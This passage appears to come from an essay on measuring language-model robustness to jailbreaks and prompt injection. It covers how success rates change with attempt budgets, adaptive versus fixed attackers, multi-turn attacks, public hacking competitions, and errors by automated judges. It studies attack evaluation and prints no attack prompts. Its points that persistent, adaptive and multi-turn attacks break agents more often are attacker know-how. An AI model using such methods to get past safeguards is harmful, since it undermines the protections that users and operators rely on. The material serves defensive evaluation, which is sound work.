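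As with image classifiers, the ranking of attacks also changes as the budget grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM did better than Text Augmentation with one attempt but was behind after 15. At 1,000 attempts, ADV-LLM's success rate was 75.2% and Text Augmentation's was 92.6%. The number of attempts needed to succeed on 95% of the requests depends on the attack too. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 484 for Text Augmentation and 320 for Jailbreak-R1, as scored by the same judge.

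Anthropic's system card shows how uneven the difficulty can be. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each scenario, and the card lists the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios broken at least once. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it acts. None of these runs had additional safeguards. The last column is calculated.

| Model | Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Predicted |
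|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, thinking | Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Opus 4.8, thinking | Coding | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 |
| Opus 5, thinking | Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Opus 4.8, thinking | Computer use | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 14 |
| Opus 4.8, no thinking | Computer use | 6.21% | 9 of 14 | 14 |

In the computer-use test, Opus 5 followed the injected instruction in about 15 of 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was roughly 7.5%. A different set of 14 could easily have included no scenarios like it, or three. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share of vulnerable scenarios would run from under 1% to about 34%.

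### Attackers who learn

Attackers can also push the curve up by learning from failures. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on seven agents, using 1,024 tasks. The fixed attack is one prewritten injection per task. The adaptive attacker starts with that injection and revises it up to 64 times in response to the agent's behaviour, stopping at the first success. These are three of the seven agents:

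| Agent | Fixed attack | Predicted for 64 independent attempts | Adaptive attack, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.41% |

The prediction is much too high for Sonnet 5 and much too low for the other two. The fixed attack had its lowest success rate against GPT-5.5 of the seven agents, while Sonnet 5 ranked fourth. Under the adaptive attack, Sonnet 5 was clearly the hardest to break. Someone who used the fixed results to choose an agent that could resist a persistent attacker would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

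Attackers can be adaptive to different degrees. Anthropic describes the attacker in its coding test as adaptive, but that attacker was optimised on earlier models and then used on the new ones. This is close to what research on image classifiers calls a transfer attack, with the older models as surrogates. Opus 5's low rate in that test may be partly due to how much it differs from those models.

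Human attackers also learn from each other. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models in three weeks, according to the organiser, Gray Swan. For several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate rose somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a strategy that worked and reused it. An evaluation that stopped at 4,000 attempts would have missed the increase.

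Sometimes the target changes during the test. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting strangers to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and make it reveal a secret file. More than 6,000 emails arrived, and none succeeded. If the attempts had been independent and equally good, this would put the success rate per email below 0.05% with 95% confidence. But they weren't independent at first, because the assistant read the emails in batches and a few obvious attacks at the top made it more suspicious of the rest. Irarrázaval then had it read each email separately. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) objected that 6,000 failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail, which is the usual problem with high counts from weak attacks.

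### What one attempt is

For an image classifier, a query is one image and one answer. There are several ways to count queries to a language model, and the choice can change which model looks safer.

In Anthropic's computer-use results for Opus 4.8, whether the model appears more robust with thinking depends on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. With thinking, slightly more attempts succeeded (7.14% against 6.21%), but fewer of the 14 scenarios were broken (seven against nine), though a difference of two scenarios could be chance. The share of successful attempts matters to someone who expects many careless attackers, while the share of broken scenarios matters more if one determined attacker needs only a single success.

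**Messages or conversations.** The networking and security company Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single messages and with conversations of about five messages on average. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these success rates:

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
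| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 did better than Opus 4.6 on single messages and worse in conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that all three of Amazon's Nova models, including Nova Micro, did better in conversations than on single messages. This is odd, because a conversation contains several messages and should give an attacker at least as many chances as one message does. The two tests must have used different attacks or requests, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of counting conversations instead of messages. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in showing that the models need outside protection.

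Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a message one time and comply with the same message the next. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) discuss a published comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first attack had 392 sampled answers per request and the second had one. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of success, 392 answers give a 98% chance of at least one success.

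In one test, Llama 2 7B answered each of 160 plain requests 50 times, with no attack applied. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best dedicated attack in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, with about 50 attempts and a different judge. The test set probably explains part of the 83%, since a model could reasonably answer many of the supposedly harmful requests.

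A long message and a short one both count as one attempt, although services charge by the token (a word or piece of a word). Computation done before the scored attempt may not count at all. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack ran 250 rounds of optimisation with 512 candidates each, or up to 128,000 candidates per request, but counted as one attempt because it submitted only the final version.

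Gray Swan's participants averaged nearly 600 attempts each, but that figure doesn't show how much work each attempt took. A skilled person may spend a day preparing one message while a program sends thousands. Hours of expert work would measure this effort better, but they are hard to compare between people, and a tool that automates the work would reduce them without any change to the model.

The number of answers an attack may sample per request can affect how it ranks against other attacks. Nguyen and colleagues first allowed an attack called Rewriting up to 25 answers per request and another, DeepInception, only one. Rewriting led by 32 percentage points on the model Vicuna. When both were allowed up to five answers, DeepInception led by 50 points. The second comparison also reduced Rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

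### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Each answer also has to be judged harmful or not, and when there are thousands of answers, another language model or a simple program normally does this. Nguyen and colleagues applied three automated judges to eight attacks on three small models. The success rate of an attack that uses translation was 96.0% when judged by a program that looks for refusal phrases, 62.7% by a trained classifier and 2.7% by a language model that rated how specific and convincing the answers were. Many of the supposed successes on one model were only translations of the request back into English. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), which also tested small models, concludes that reported success can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

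More attempts make the judge's errors worse. Suppose a model never complies, but the judge wrongly passes a share *f* of its answers. If the errors are independent, the reported success rate is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

With *f* = 1% and *k* = 100, this perfectly safe model appears to fail on 63% of requests. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers from Llama 2 for each of 50 unaltered requests, so such errors could add up. With one answer per request, neither the refusal-phrase program nor the language-model judge had recorded any successes. With 100, the program recorded a success on every request and the judge on half of them. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

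A judge can also favour one model over another. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate as

TPR · *t* + FPR · (1 − *t*),

where *t* is the true rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. One model still gets a measured rate of 46% and the other 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on them.

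*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with more than 6,000 human labels and finds them on average only slightly better than chance. This understates how well the judges perform in general, because the labels cover only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful and leave out the many plain refusals that any judge would recognise. But reported success rates count those marked answers. The paper also finds that false positives from the judges accounted for an especially large part of the apparent success of an attack with up to 10,000 tries per request.

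The definition of success can matter as much as the judge's accuracy. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 4.7% of attempts on Gray Swan's older benchmark and 0.5% in Gray Swan's competition. The benchmark used attacks already known to be strong, while the competition's rate covers every chat, including early experiments. For an attack to count as a success in the competition, the agent also had to hide the harmful action from the user. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) reports that, on one benchmark, injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within three attempts in 32.4% of cases when they aimed for an incorrect result close to the user's task, and in 5.7% when they aimed for a harmful result.

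### What carries over from image classifiers

Some lessons apply to language models almost unchanged. Chouldechova and colleagues borrow the idea of a probabilistic threat model from earlier work on machine-learning security, and argue that two success rates are comparable only if the attacker's goals, the conditions and the rule for combining attempts match. Reporting these details is the counterpart of stating the norm, ε, goal and budget. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. This is consistent with the record of defenses that add noise or alter scores, which stopped standard attacks much better than attacks adapted to them.

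An attacker who wants one harmful answer from a chat model can benefit from repeating a prompt, because the answers vary randomly and a single rare one is enough. Repeating a query to an image classifier helps only if the classifier is noisy, and then mainly by letting the attacker average out the noise.

Language models differ most from classifiers in how an attack's success is checked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* contrasts language models with classification tasks, where researchers can assess robustness directly. For example, anyone can submit an adversarial picture to ResNet-50 and see the wrong label. But if a judge reports that a chat model complied on the eighth attempt, that count is only as reliable as the judge, so even a low count can be wrong unless a person has read the answer.
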